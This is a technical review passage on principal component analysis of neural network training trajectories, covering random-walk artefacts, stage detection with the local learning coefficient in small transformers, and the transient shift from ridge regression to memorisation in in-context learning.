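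The same could happen in training. If many probe outputs rose from 0 to 1 along the same S-shaped curve, some slightly earlier than others, PC1 would follow the rise and PC2 would follow its rate of change, which increases and then decreases. A reader might infer that the network had built some temporary structure and then discarded it, even though every output had simply risen and stayed there.

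Such curves have misled people who knew principal component analysis (PCA) well. *The purposeful drunkard* describes a PCA plot of the output of a random sampling procedure that was unbiased by every large-scale measure. The top two components showed strange curves, and the author and a colleague decided that the sampler must be drifting in hidden directions. The author later ran PCA on a plain random walk and saw similar pictures.

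Protein researchers met the problem earlier. Hess (2000), in *Similarities between principal components of protein dynamics and random diffusion*, derived the cosines for random diffusion and pointed out that the leading components of large simulated proteins often look like them. The field turned the resemblance into a test. GROMACS's *Covariance analysis*, a chapter in the manual of a molecular simulation program, defines the cosine content of component i over a simulation of length T as

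(2/T) · (∫ cos(iπt/T) p_i(t) dt)² / ∫ p_i(t)² dt

The cosine content of the i-th principal component is 1 when the component is a perfect cosine with i half-periods. Values close to 1 for the first few components suggest that random diffusion produced the largest movements. Schultze (2021) examines the same question for time-lagged independent component analysis, a related method that also uses the time order of the snapshots.

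A real turn in the trajectory can also have a high cosine content. The previous section's example, in which one output rises by 2 and then another by 1, has a real turn, yet its cosine content is 0.97 for PC1 and 0.80 for PC2 (replacing the integrals by sums over its four checkpoints). The Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry similarly explains in its notes on protein simulation that a cosine shows the motion has not settled into equilibrium, but that the direction of the motion may still be meaningful. A network that is still training should therefore show some cosine content.

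### Can the turns still mean something?

The strongest defence of these curves is in the comments on *The purposeful drunkard*. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and co-author of Carroll and colleagues' paper, agrees that researchers have embarrassed themselves over Lissajous curves, but says that such a curve can still have meaningful turns. He claims that when a process develops in stages, PC1 tends to become a "developmental clock" that advances with the amount of change rather than the number of training steps. The turn in PC2 then tends to fall at the midpoint of development, wherever that is in the run.

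A small example shows the difference between the two kinds of time. Suppose a run has 100 checkpoints, and the output is (0, 0) at the first, (1, 0) at the second and (1, 1) at the other 98. Measured from the first checkpoint, PC1 rises from 0 to 0.53 to 1.38, and PC2 goes from 0 to −0.85 and back to −0.32. The turn is at checkpoint 2, between the two changes in output, far from the middle of the run at checkpoint 50.

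On Murfet's account, PC2 divides the range of PC1 into two halves in the first Lissajous curve, and later components divide it again, like the branches of a binary tree. He conjectures that these divisions help locate any abrupt transitions in training. He reports getting some way towards a proof before moving on to other work, and says that the conjecture seems to fit some real cases, including his own group's, but he advises treating it with caution. He also says that the clock by itself implies no connection with phase transitions.

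The three-output table at the start of this section shows why the plot cannot tell us whether a curve is only an artefact. Its four checkpoints could come from a random walk or from a network that learned three separate skills in order. Both would give the same distances between checkpoints, and therefore the same principal components. In the second case the turn does fall in the middle of a meaningful sequence, but we would need evidence from outside the plot to know that the sequence is meaningful.

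### Controls

A random walk is easy to simulate, and hardmath123's code runs one with 200 steps in 1,024 dimensions in a few lines. For a fair comparison, the researcher should measure the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints in the training run and take a step of the same length in a random direction, so that the simulated walk preserves any shrinking of the updates. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range for quantities such as the share of variance in PC1 or the position of the turn in PC2.

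When several runs go into one analysis, the baseline needs one random walk per run. For 24 independent walks from a common start, with equal steps and evenly spaced checkpoints, two components would explain only about 7% of the variance, compared with 76% for one walk. The 27.5% in Carroll and colleagues' joint analysis is lower than the figures for single runs but well above this rough baseline. Their transformers evidently shared a good deal of movement, though uneven checkpoint spacing makes the comparison inexact.

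Shuffling the steps is a stricter test because it uses the run's own changes. The researcher takes the differences between successive checkpoints, puts them in random order and adds them up again. The shuffled path has the same start and end and differs only in the order of its steps. If PC2 usually turns in the same place after shuffling, the turn is not evidence of a sequence of stages. Shuffling only within short windows roughly preserves any decline in step size.

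Shuffling the checkpoints doesn't help, since PCA ignores their order. One commenter on *The purposeful drunkard* suggests scrambling the data to break up its correlations and comparing the eigenvalues before and after. This test can't distinguish a real curve from a random-walk artefact, because a plain random walk would also appear significant. It has about 61% of its variance in PC1, far more than scrambled data would.

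Economic series that drift over time pose a similar problem, and Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, advise always comparing an analysis of the levels with one of the differences. For a network, this means running PCA on the changes between checkpoints as well as on the outputs. Suppose the network learns three skills in turn, taking ten equal steps for each. The 30 changes point in only three directions, and after centring, two components explain all of their variance. If the outputs instead followed a 30-step random walk, each component of the changes would explain only about 3%.

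Changing which checkpoints are analysed can also expose an artefact. The PC2 cosine of a random walk turns halfway through whatever stretch the researcher analyses. If a run of 100,000 steps has its turn at step 50,000, and analysing only the first 60,000 steps moves the turn to step 30,000, the turn is an artefact of PCA, since a real event would stay at the same step. Saving checkpoints more often also helps, because the staged run moves in straight lines between its corners, while a random walk shows new random directions. The two can also be distinguished without PCA, because doubling the number of steps between two checkpoints doubles their squared distance in a random walk and quadruples it in steady motion.

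The best evidence that a turn is real comes from a measure computed without PCA, such as the loss on unfamiliar data or the local learning coefficient, which estimates a solution's complexity from how many nearby weight settings have almost the same loss. The measure should change at the training step where the curve turns, preferably in several runs that turn at different steps. If every run turns at its midpoint, a measure that also changes there adds little evidence. Choosing the measure before looking at the plot also matters, because a researcher who tries twenty measures will probably find one that changes at the right step.

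## What do developmental maps of small transformers show?

The earliest principal-component curves of transformer training were published with separate measurements that changed when the curves turned. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th.

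### The turn that came with induction heads

The suspected mechanism was the induction head, an attention head that completes patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. It depends on another head, in an earlier layer, that records at each position which token came before. An ordinary transformer therefore needs at least two layers to form an induction head.

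In models with two or more layers, in-context learning improved abruptly during a short window early in training. The loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th before the window, and about 0.4 nats below it afterwards (a nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues also recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens and ran one joint PCA over the snapshots of several models. The resulting training paths pivoted inside the window, which the researchers had chosen from the slope of the in-context learning score, not from the PCA plot. The path of the one-layer model, which formed no induction heads and gained little in-context learning, did not pivot.

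The one-layer model is a useful control, because it saw the same examples in the same order. If PCA's habit of turning smooth paths into waves had been the only cause of the pivot, the one-layer path should have had one too. The timing in the small models also helps a little. Their 200 snapshots were evenly spaced over about 10 billion tokens of training and their transition came at roughly 1 to 3 billion, well before the midpoint, where a plain random walk would turn. (Updates that shrink during training would bring a random walk's turn forward, so this is not decisive.)

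In the large models, the timing of the turn does not help show whether the path reflects the transition or random change. Most of these models had 15 snapshots, nearly all taken at twice the step number of the one before. The middle snapshot fell at about 4.3 billion tokens, inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion that Olsson and colleagues give for the transition. If the predictions changed by about the same amount with each doubling, a path of independent random changes would also turn there. They say that a coincidence in time is weaker evidence with only 15 points.

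Their experiments are stronger evidence than the curves. In one, they changed the architecture to let each head blend information about a token with information about the token before it, so that a single layer could act as an induction head. A one-layer model with this change went through the transition, and a two-layer model with it did so earlier than usual. In another, they removed induction heads from small attention-only models, and almost all the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this test on the large models. They also point out that the window might be when a model learns to combine its layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

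### Waddington's landscape and the local learning coefficient

Hoogland and colleagues wanted to find stages of training without knowing in advance what changes in them, whereas Olsson and colleagues knew which structure they were looking for. In the first version of their paper, from February 2024, Hoogland and colleagues borrow a picture of cell development that the biologist C. H. Waddington published in 1957. In this picture, a cell that can become many types starts at the top of a landscape and travels down to its final type. No two cells take exactly the same route, but all cells of one type pass the same features of the terrain, which are the milestones of their development. Hoogland and colleagues ask whether training has a landscape of this kind.

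The developmental maps cover two kinds of small transformer. The language model had two attention layers with eight heads each and trained on about 5 billion tokens over 50,000 steps. The regression model had about 50,000 parameters and trained for 500,000 steps to predict a number from example pairs.

The main measure behind these maps was the local learning coefficient (LLC), from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Around a minimum of the loss is a region of weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and the exponent λ is the LLC. For a single weight w with loss w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε, so its width is 2ε^(1/2) and the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes nothing. A loss of 100w² still gives 1/2, so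 the LLC doesn't measure how steeply the loss rises. Contributions from independent weights add up, so a minimum with d ordinary quadratic directions has an LLC of d/2. A lower LLC means a simpler solution, whose weights can change in more ways without raising the loss much.

Nobody can compute that volume for millions of weights, so the researchers estimated the LLC by sampling. A random process wanders around the checkpoint w*, drawn towards low loss and back towards w*, and the estimate is

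λ̂ = nβ · ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) )

where L_n is the loss on n examples, E is the average over the sampled weights, and β is 1/log n. The more freely the weights can move without raising the loss, the smaller the estimate. Estimating it for the whole run took around 200 hours on a graphics processor, against about 6 hours to train the language model. The theory also assumes that w* is a minimum, which a checkpoint in mid-training normally isn't. Hoogland and colleagues concede that their use of the estimator goes beyond what the theory justifies.

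The reason for expecting stages is a formula for the free energy of a region of weights, which is lower for regions that Bayesian inference favours:

F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

Suppose one region has loss 0.5 and a local learning coefficient (LLC) of 5, and another has loss 0.4 and an LLC of 15. The second becomes preferable when 0.1n exceeds 10·log n, so the preference switches abruptly from the simpler solution to the more accurate one at about 650 examples. How closely ordinary training resembles Bayesian inference is unclear, and the researchers use the formula as motivation. They smooth the LLC curve, take its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and mark a boundary wherever the slope reaches zero. Between two stretches of rising LLC, the slope only comes near zero, so they have to choose how close to zero counts as a boundary.

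### What the models learned in each stage

For the language model this procedure gave five stages.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
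| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

The last column comes from measurements that don't involve the LLC. For example, the model's predictions came closest to the true frequencies of token pairs near step 900. Deleting its information about token positions made no difference to its loss before then, but increased the loss afterward. This boundary is therefore well supported. A one-layer model changed in the same ways at the same step, but its LLC also showed an earlier boundary, which the researchers did not investigate closely.

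A stage boundary does not mark when a structure begins to form. The two heads that became induction heads in LM4 began reading the output of first-layer heads near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before their attention showed the characteristic pattern. The measurements were also not blind tests, because the researchers searched for changes that might belong to each stage. They found such changes in four of the five stages.

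The regression model also went through five stages. In the first, up to step 1,000, it learned to ignore the examples and predict the average answer, zero. In the second, up to step 40,000, it learned to use the examples. Over the next two stages, ending at steps 126,000 and 320,000, it improved slightly on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and many of the weights that rescale its internal signals fell to zero. The LLC fell by 12.3 in the third stage and 44.1 in the fourth. A weight of zero makes the weights that depend on it irrelevant, which would lower the LLC, but the researchers did not establish that this was the cause. Little changed in the fifth stage. The stage boundaries shifted slightly across five seeds but kept their order.

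### Forms

Hoogland and colleagues used PCA as corroboration. They looked for special points on the smoothed curves in plots of each pair of the first three components, and they needed some geometry to define which points were special.

At each point of a plane curve there is one circle that fits the curve most closely, called the osculating circle. Its radius is small where the curve bends sharply. As a point moves along the curve, the centre of its circle moves too, and traces a second curve, the evolute. At a vertex the centre comes to a momentary halt, so that the original curve behaves as if it were in orbit around a fixed point. The parabola (t, 1 − t²) has a vertex at t = 0, with its circle centred on (0, ½). The squared distance from the parabola to that centre is

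t² + (½ − t²)² = ¼ + t⁴

which barely changes near t = 0. A cusp is a point where the first and second derivatives of the curve are both zero, so that the curve stops and may leave in a new direction.

A form, a term borrowed from the mathematician René Thom, consists of a training step and a point f* in the space of the first three components. At that step, each of the three plots of pairs of components must have either a cusp at f* or a vertex whose osculating circle is centred on f*. Since f* is a point in output space, it has a value for every probe output, and researchers can inspect those values even though no checkpoint produced them.

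The paper includes a toy account of how a form could arise. The network can quickly learn a crude rule for some inputs. It moves toward that rule until getting closer no longer helps, then stays at a nearly constant distance from it while learning other things. The loss keeps falling throughout, so a form need not coincide with a plateau in the loss.

The definition has a problem, however. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the coordinates of the path measured from f*. In each plot the line from the curve to the circle's centre is perpendicular to the curve, so

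g₁g₁′ + g₂g₂′ = 0, g₁g₁′ + g₃g₃′ = 0, g₂g₂′ + g₃g₃′ = 0

and the only solution is that every product g_k·g_k′ is zero. The vertex condition requires the next derivative, g_k′² + g_k·g_k″, to be zero as well. If g_k is not zero, the first condition makes g_k′ zero. If g_k is zero, the second one does. An exact form can therefore occur only where the path stands still in all three components at once, and the researchers report no such halt in their trajectories.

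The definition in their appendix, by contrast, is too broad. It requires only that the first three derivatives of the squared distance from the path to f*, in the three-dimensional space, be zero. Almost every point on a curve in three dimensions has a centre with this property. For the helix (cos t, sin t, t), the squared distance to the point (−1, 0, 0) is about 4 + t⁴/12 near t = 0. A helix has the same shape at every point, so every point on it would be a form.

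The forms the researchers found must therefore be approximate. They are moments when the curves in all three plots seem to bend around a common centre. At an exact form, each component should either be at a peak or trough or equal the corresponding coordinate of f*. In one of the researchers' own checks, PC1 was 109 instead of 99 at the first language form, and −31 instead of −21 at the second. PC2 matched exactly at the second form, at 33.

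### Do the forms fall on the boundaries?

| Model | Boundary from the LLC | Nearby form | Form ÷ boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | none | – |
| Language | 6,500 | 7,000 | 1.08 |
| Language | 8,500 | none | – |
| Language | 17,000 | 17,700 | 1.04 |
| Regression | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2.50 |
| Regression | 40,000 | 34,500 | 0.86 |
| Regression | 126,000 | 106,100 | 0.84 |
| Regression | 320,000 | 168,900 | 0.53 |

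The language model's two forms are close to two of its four boundaries. In the regression model, two forms are within about 16% of a boundary, one occurs at two and a half times the step of the boundary it should match, and one falls in the middle of a stage. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that a looser rule for plateaus would reveal more boundaries, at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000. The last of these is closer to the mid-stage form but still 50,000 steps away, and doubling the number of boundaries makes near matches by chance more likely.

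The first language form has high values mostly where the next token begins a new word and low values mostly where the current word continues, which amounts to a rule of thumb that words are short. This content closely resembles that of PC1, and the direction of greatest variation in a language model's outputs will probably be interpretable whether or not the path turns at step 7,000. The first form's interpretability therefore supports the choice of axes more than the timing of the turn. The second form picks out places where an induction head would predict the next token correctly, and it comes just after the stage in which those heads formed. It is better evidence for the timing than the first form, because the same measurements distinguish it from PC2.

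### How close the curves come to a random walk

Hoogland and colleagues address this difficulty in an appendix, where they treat the wave-like curves of a random walk as the null hypothesis but add that a plot resembling them can still be meaningful. They plotted each component against time beside the components of a simulated walk, and many of their components resembled the walk's waves only in some stages of training. They did not compare the components' shares of variance in the appendix, though this would be easy to do.

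| Path | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC1 ÷ PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% | 3.7 |
| Random walk | 60.8% | 15.2% | 6.8% | 4.0 |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% | 8.1 |

The language model's shares of variance nearly match those of a long random walk with equal steps. The regression model has more of its variance in PC1 relative to the rest, as a path with a steady drift in one direction would. These comparisons are rough because real runs have unequal steps.

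Given the match, it is unsurprising that three components hold 78% of the language model's variance. The match also weakens the forms as independent support for the boundaries, since PCA would give smooth curves with turns in them anyway. It doesn't affect the boundaries themselves, because the LLC calculation and the measurements of token pairs, attention and in-context learning use no principal components. It also doesn't show that the model's outputs wandered at random, since learning unrelated skills one after another would give the same shares of variance. Shuffling the run's own steps, as the previous section described, would show whether the turns near steps 7,000 and 17,700 depend on the order in which the changes happened.

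*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a revision of the same paper, keeps the stages but drops the forms. It divides training by LLC plateaus alone. The boundaries and the changes in loss and LLC are the same as before, and other seeds gave similar divisions. The method now has four steps (train the models, estimate the LLC, divide the run, look for changes in structure and behaviour), none of which is PCA. The revision cites Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying loss landscapes with dimensionality reduction, which may partly explain the change, though that passage does not discuss forms. The claims are also milder, with the discrete stages of in-context learning in the 2024 version becoming approximate stages and suggestive evidence in the revision. Several of the researchers also worked on the 2025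 study by Carroll and colleagues, so they had not given up on trajectory PCA.

### A map of tokens instead of checkpoints

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of map for the same language model. Each point is a token in its context, described by 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one for each attention head. The map contains no path, so it avoids the random-walk problem.

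A susceptibility measures how a head is involved in predicting a token. To estimate it, researchers sample small changes to the weights, favouring those that do not raise the overall loss much. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance between the rise in overall loss caused by changes to the head and the rise in the token's loss relative to the average. Suppose three changes raise the overall loss by 0, 1 and 2 units and the token's relative loss by 0, 2 and 4. The covariance is 10/3 − 1 × 2 = 4/3, so the susceptibility is −4/3. Changes to the head that raise the overall loss tend to raise this token's loss by more than the average, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes the token harder to predict.

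Wang and colleagues plotted the 16 numbers using UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points in the original space close together. They drew maps at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, and coloured the tokens by type, such as the start of a word, a number or a space. The final map is a long, thin shape with bands of colour, which they named the rainbow serpent. Most heads help to predict the tokens at one end and hinder prediction of the tokens at the other. The shape is thin because PC1 explains 98.81% of the variance in susceptibilities at step 900 and 95.19% at the end.

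At step 900 the colours are mostly mixed, but they separate quickly between steps 900 and 9,000. While the induction heads form, tokens that repeat an earlier pattern move away from the rest and the body thickens, which agrees with the earlier account of LM3 and LM4. The map also shows a cluster of spaces and line breaks sticking out from the body, which earlier studies of this model had missed. Wang and colleagues call this cluster the spacing fin and connect it with the counting of space tokens.

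The four maps cannot confirm the stage boundaries because the researchers chose the checkpoints to match those boundaries. UMAP also distorts the distances between far-apart groups and spreads points out evenly even when the data are not evenly spread. The separation between the serpent's back and belly comes from less than 5% of the variance, but a reader could easily take it for a difference as large as the one between head and tail. Wang and colleagues therefore rely on large features and also plot the average susceptibility of each type of token over training, which doesn't involve UMAP.

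Three more training runs, with different starting weights and data order, produced maps in which the same types of token tend to lie in the same places. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, though all four models share an architecture, a dataset and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). The tokenizer matters for the fin in particular because it often makes a space its own token. A model whose tokenizer attached spaces to words would have fewer space tokens to count.

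## How does the path change when the training data change?

In the small models of the previous section, runs that differed only in their random seed mostly passed through the same stages. Carroll and colleagues instead fixed the seed and varied the training data across 24 transformers that learned to do linear regression from examples. Some first learned a general method and later replaced it with one that works only on the problems in the training set.

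### Two ways to predict the next answer

Each sequence follows a hidden rule, called a task, which is a list t of eight coefficients. Each output y is t·x plus random noise of variance σ² = 0.125, where the input x is also a list of eight numbers. Before training, the researchers draw M tasks from a bell-shaped distribution, and every training sequence uses one of them. Raventós and colleagues introduced this setting in 2023, along with two ideal predictors for it.

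The discrete minimum mean squared error predictor (dMMSE) uses a list of the M training tasks. It weights each task by how well it fits the examples so far, then takes the average:

t̂ = Σ_m w_m t_m / Σ_m w_m, where w_m = exp( −Σ_j (y_j − t_m·x_j)² / 2σ² )

No predictor has a smaller average error on the training tasks. The other ideal predictor, ridge regression, assumes only that tasks come from the bell-shaped distribution:

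t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

The rows of X are the inputs so far, and Y holds their outputs. Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. Unlike dMMSE, which memorises the list of training tasks, ridge regression generalises and works equally well on tasks that are not on the list.

Suppose a task has one coefficient, the training tasks are t = 1 and t = −1, and the only example so far is x = 1, y = 0.2. The first task misses the example by 0.8 and the second by 1.2, so their weights are exp(−2.56) = 0.077 and exp(−5.76) = 0.003. The memorising estimate is about 0.92, compared with a ridge estimate of 0.2/1.125, or about 0.18.

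If the hidden task is one of the two, the memorising estimate is much better, with an expected squared error of 0.15 for a next input of 1, against 0.70 for ridge (leaving out the noise in the next output). If the true coefficient is instead 0.2, the ridge estimate is off by 0.02 and the memorising estimate by 0.72. The two estimates get closer as the list of tasks grows. With nine tasks spaced evenly from −2 to 2, the memorising estimate for the same example is 0.20, close to the ridge estimate.

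### Twenty-four runs from one starting point

The 24 runs of the two-layer transformer differed only in M, the number of training tasks, which went up to 32,768 in all but the last run. That run, written M = ∞, drew a new task for every sequence. Each run lasted 150,000 steps. The task lists were nested, so the model with 32 tasks was trained on all the tasks of the model with 16. Besides running the joint trajectory PCA, Carroll and colleagues measured each checkpoint's out-of-distribution loss, which is its error on sequences from newly drawn tasks.

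| Training tasks (M) | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Path | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | Straight to memorising | dMMSE |
| 16 | 2,570 | Bends towards ridge, then leaves | dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | Bends towards ridge, then leaves | dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | Bends towards ridge, then leaves | dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | Approaches ridge and partly leaves | Between the two |
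| 512 | 34,400 | Goes to ridge and stays | Ridge |
| ∞ | 150,000 | Goes to ridge and stays | Ridge |

With very few tasks, the path runs directly to dMMSE, the memorising solution. From 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks falls towards that of ridge and then climbs to that of dMMSE, a pattern Carroll and colleagues call transient ridge. As the number of tasks grows, the path comes closer to ridge and leaves it later. From 362 tasks upwards, the runs stay at ridge. The changes between these regimes are gradual, with a slight dip in the loss at 6 and 8 tasks and a partial rise at 182 and 256.

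Three smaller transformers gave similar curves. Carroll and colleagues used a single seed for each value of M, so their results don't show how much the boundaries would move between seeds. The orderly change from one M to the next still makes it unlikely that the bend is a chance result of one run.

### What the second component measures

PC1 tracks progress on the task that all the runs share, and PC2 tracks how the runs use the first few examples of a sequence. Two, three or four examples can't determine eight coefficients, so ridge gives an estimate close to zero, while a predictor with a short list of possible tasks can often already identify the right one. The third, fourth and fifth predictions, which come after two, three and four examples, therefore contribute most to PC2.

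The plot still leaves out most of what changed, because its two components hold only 27.5% of the variance.

Carroll and colleagues trust the bend in the path only because the loss on new tasks turns at the same steps. This is a better check than most because the loss comes from different input sequences and the turns fall at different steps in different runs, from about step 2,600 with 16 tasks to step 14,700 with 128. The arch that all the curves share may still come from PCA, and the researchers rely on the differences between runs. The agreement doesn't show why the path turns, because any change in how the network handles short contexts would affect both measures.

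### Loss against complexity

Training lowers the loss, and the memorising predictor has the lowest loss, so it is odd that a network should approach ridge at all. If ridge is somehow easier to reach, it is also odd that the network should leave it. Carroll and colleagues explain both with the free-energy formula that Hoogland and colleagues used to motivate their stages. Subtracting the formula for one solution from the formula for the other gives the log-odds of ridge over memorising:

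log (p_ridge / p_mem) ≈ (λ_mem − λ_ridge)·log n − (L_ridge − L_mem)·n

The first term, the gap in the local learning coefficient (LLC) λ, favours the simpler solution when the number of examples n is small, while the second, the gap in the loss L, favours the more accurate one as n grows. In the earlier example, with a loss gap of 0.1 and an LLC gap of 10, the preferred solution switched at about 650 examples. Reducing the loss gap to 0.01 moves the switch to about 9,100 examples, and also doubling the LLC gap moves it to about 19,800.

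More training tasks should have both effects, because the two predictors become more alike and the list to memorise gets longer. With few tasks, memorising should be both simpler and more accurate, so the path should go straight to it. With an intermediate number, ridge should be simpler but slightly less accurate, so the path should approach ridge first and then move to memorising. With many tasks, training should end before the path switches from ridge to memorising.

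The part of this explanation about loss is easy to check, and the gap between the two formulas does shrink as M grows. The part about the LLC is harder to check because the LLC is a property of a particular network, not of a formula. Carroll and colleagues therefore estimated it for the fully trained transformers. Among the transformers that memorised, the estimated LLC rose with M and crossed the value for M = ∞ at around the number of tasks where transience begins, as the explanation predicts.

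However, the estimate stopped rising above 32 tasks, although the list of tasks was still growing. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks only partly implement dMMSE. The sampling used for the estimates also had not converged for the final checkpoints of the runs with few tasks, which form the rising part of the curve. In some runs, the LLC spiked at about the training step where the network moved away from ridge. In runs with more tasks the spike was weak or absent, possibly because a general fall in the LLC at about that time hid it.

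The formula describes Bayesian inference, whereas a transformer learns by gradient descent. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, rules that give the probability of each next symbol from the current one. The network memorised the chains when there were fewer than about 94, but formed induction heads and generalised to new chains when there were more. The researchers then slowed the learning of one part of the generalising circuit by rescaling its gradient, and the threshold roughly doubled. The architecture, the data and the loss of every possible solution stayed the same, so the log-odds would predict no change. Learning speed therefore also affects the path, at least at the boundary between memorising and generalising.

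### Replications

Transience also occurs outside regression. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh and colleagues (2023) described a similar loss of in-context learning, in which the network went from using the examples in its context to using labels stored in its weights. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found transience in linear regression, classification, and estimating the contents of an urn from a sample of balls.

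They placed each checkpoint on a scale from 0, where it predicts like the generalising formula, to 1, where it predicts like the memorising one. The scale is a one-dimensional path whose axis the researchers chose in advance, whereas Carroll and colleagues' PCA found a similar axis from the data. They then modelled the log-odds of memorising over generalising:

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − log 2·(K_M^β − K_G^β)

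Here N is the number of training steps and ΔL is the difference in loss. K_M and K_G are the sizes, in bits, of the two predictors' compressed programs, and the memorising program includes the table of tasks. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the transformers' predictions. The fit covered 72 combinations of settings with 11 training runs each, and for linear regression the model matched the predictions with an average R² of 0.97 (1 would be perfect).

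This is a more demanding test of the trade-off than the LLC comparison, because it predicts the network's actual outputs. The fit is still somewhat flexible. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants for every combination, left out the earliest part of training, and in three classification settings multiplied the size of the generalising program by five because the model otherwise failed.

Two other groups found that the number of training tasks has a similar effect. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) tested transformers on tasks that lie between the training tasks. The transformers did about as well as dMMSE when trained on few tasks, and better when trained on many. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) studied a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model's test loss rose during training with 10 tasks and fell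 steadily with 100.

### Is ridge an unfinished version of memorising?

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain transient ridge without two competing solutions. The example with tasks 1 and −1 shows the idea. After one example (x₁, y₁), the memorising prediction for the next input x₂ works out as

x₂·tanh(x₁y₁/σ²)

For small z, tanh z = z − z³/3 + …, so the first term of the prediction is a multiple of x₁y₁x₂, which has degree three, and the next is a multiple of x₁³y₁³x₂, which has degree seven. The ridge prediction, x₁y₁x₂/(x₁² + σ²), also contains the product x₁y₁x₂. A learner that learns low-degree terms first will therefore predict roughly as ridge does before it memorises.

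Turnbull and Simon showed that kernel regression learns in this order. Kernel regression predicts from a weighted sum of the training answers, using a fixed measure of similarity, so it can't build new internal structure. As the number of training sequences grows, it first learns the average task, then the degree-three term, and then the higher terms that encode the particular training tasks. They saw the same order in a network whose inner layer stays at its random starting values. The network's error on new tasks was lowest once it had learned the degree-three term, and rose again after about 10 million sequences. On this account, transient ridge is a case of underfitting.

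However, the degree-three term only roughly approximates ridge. On average it recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true coefficients, where L is the number of examples and d the number of coefficients. For 16 examples and 8 coefficients, this is 64%. A transformer that matches ridge closely must have learned more than this term, and Turnbull and Simon conjecture that it learns a helpful degree-five term early.

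The researchers also tested 12-layer transformers, which do build internal structure. They trained each one on 256 tasks but varied the tasks' kurtosis, which measures how far a distribution's shape departs from a bell curve. When the set of tasks is symmetric, the first term that allows memorising depends on the kurtosis. With ordinary tasks, the network approached ridge and then memorised. With 30% of the ordinary kurtosis it memorised later, and with none it stayed near ridge for the whole run.

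This result is difficult to explain if the number of tasks alone sets the complexity. A table of 256 tasks takes about as many bits to store whatever their kurtosis, so the compressed size in Wurgaft and colleagues' model would hardly change. Carroll and colleagues' version is harder to rule out, because the LLC could differ between the two sets of tasks. The PCA curves can't show whether the path visits a separate ridge solution or passes ridge on the way to memorising, because both paths would look the same on the plot.

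### Why do some runs never leave ridge?

According to the log-odds formula, every run with a finite number of tasks should eventually memorise, but the runs with 362 or more never did. Carroll and colleagues consider four possible reasons: the network may be too small to store the tasks, training may have been too short, the network may lose its ability to change partway through, or training may not follow the Bayesian formula. The smaller transformers stopped showing transience at slightly fewer tasks, which suggests that size plays some part. Short training is not an obvious cause, since the run with 362 tasks had its lowest loss on new tasks at step 28,300 and then had more than 120,000 steps to switch to memorising.

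Wurgaft and colleagues found signs that even this may be too short. Some of their transformers that seemed settled on ridge were still approaching the memorising predictor, and faster than they were approaching ridge. In the urn task, they got networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks to leave the generalising solution by training for up to 2 million and 10 million steps while gradually lowering the learning rate. At a constant learning rate, many runs levelled off before fully memorising. Carroll and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the first 50,000 steps, which may have contributed to the threshold they saw. In linear regression, though, lengthening the initial warm-up from 500 to 5,000 steps removed most of the benefit of lowering the learning rate.

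Gibson and colleagues argue that there is a hard limit of about 7,000 Markov chains, at which a network would never begin to memorise. The time a network spent generalising before it began to memorise grew as (7,000 − K)⁻², where K is the number of chains. They attribute the limit to how many chains the memorising circuit can store. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula instead gives a time that grows rapidly but stays finite as long as the two predictors differ. The limit of 7,000 comes from extrapolating a fitted curve. It is difficult to test by training for longer, because the training loss keeps falling slowly and a network that seems settled may still memorise later.

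## How can networks of different architectures be placed in one space?

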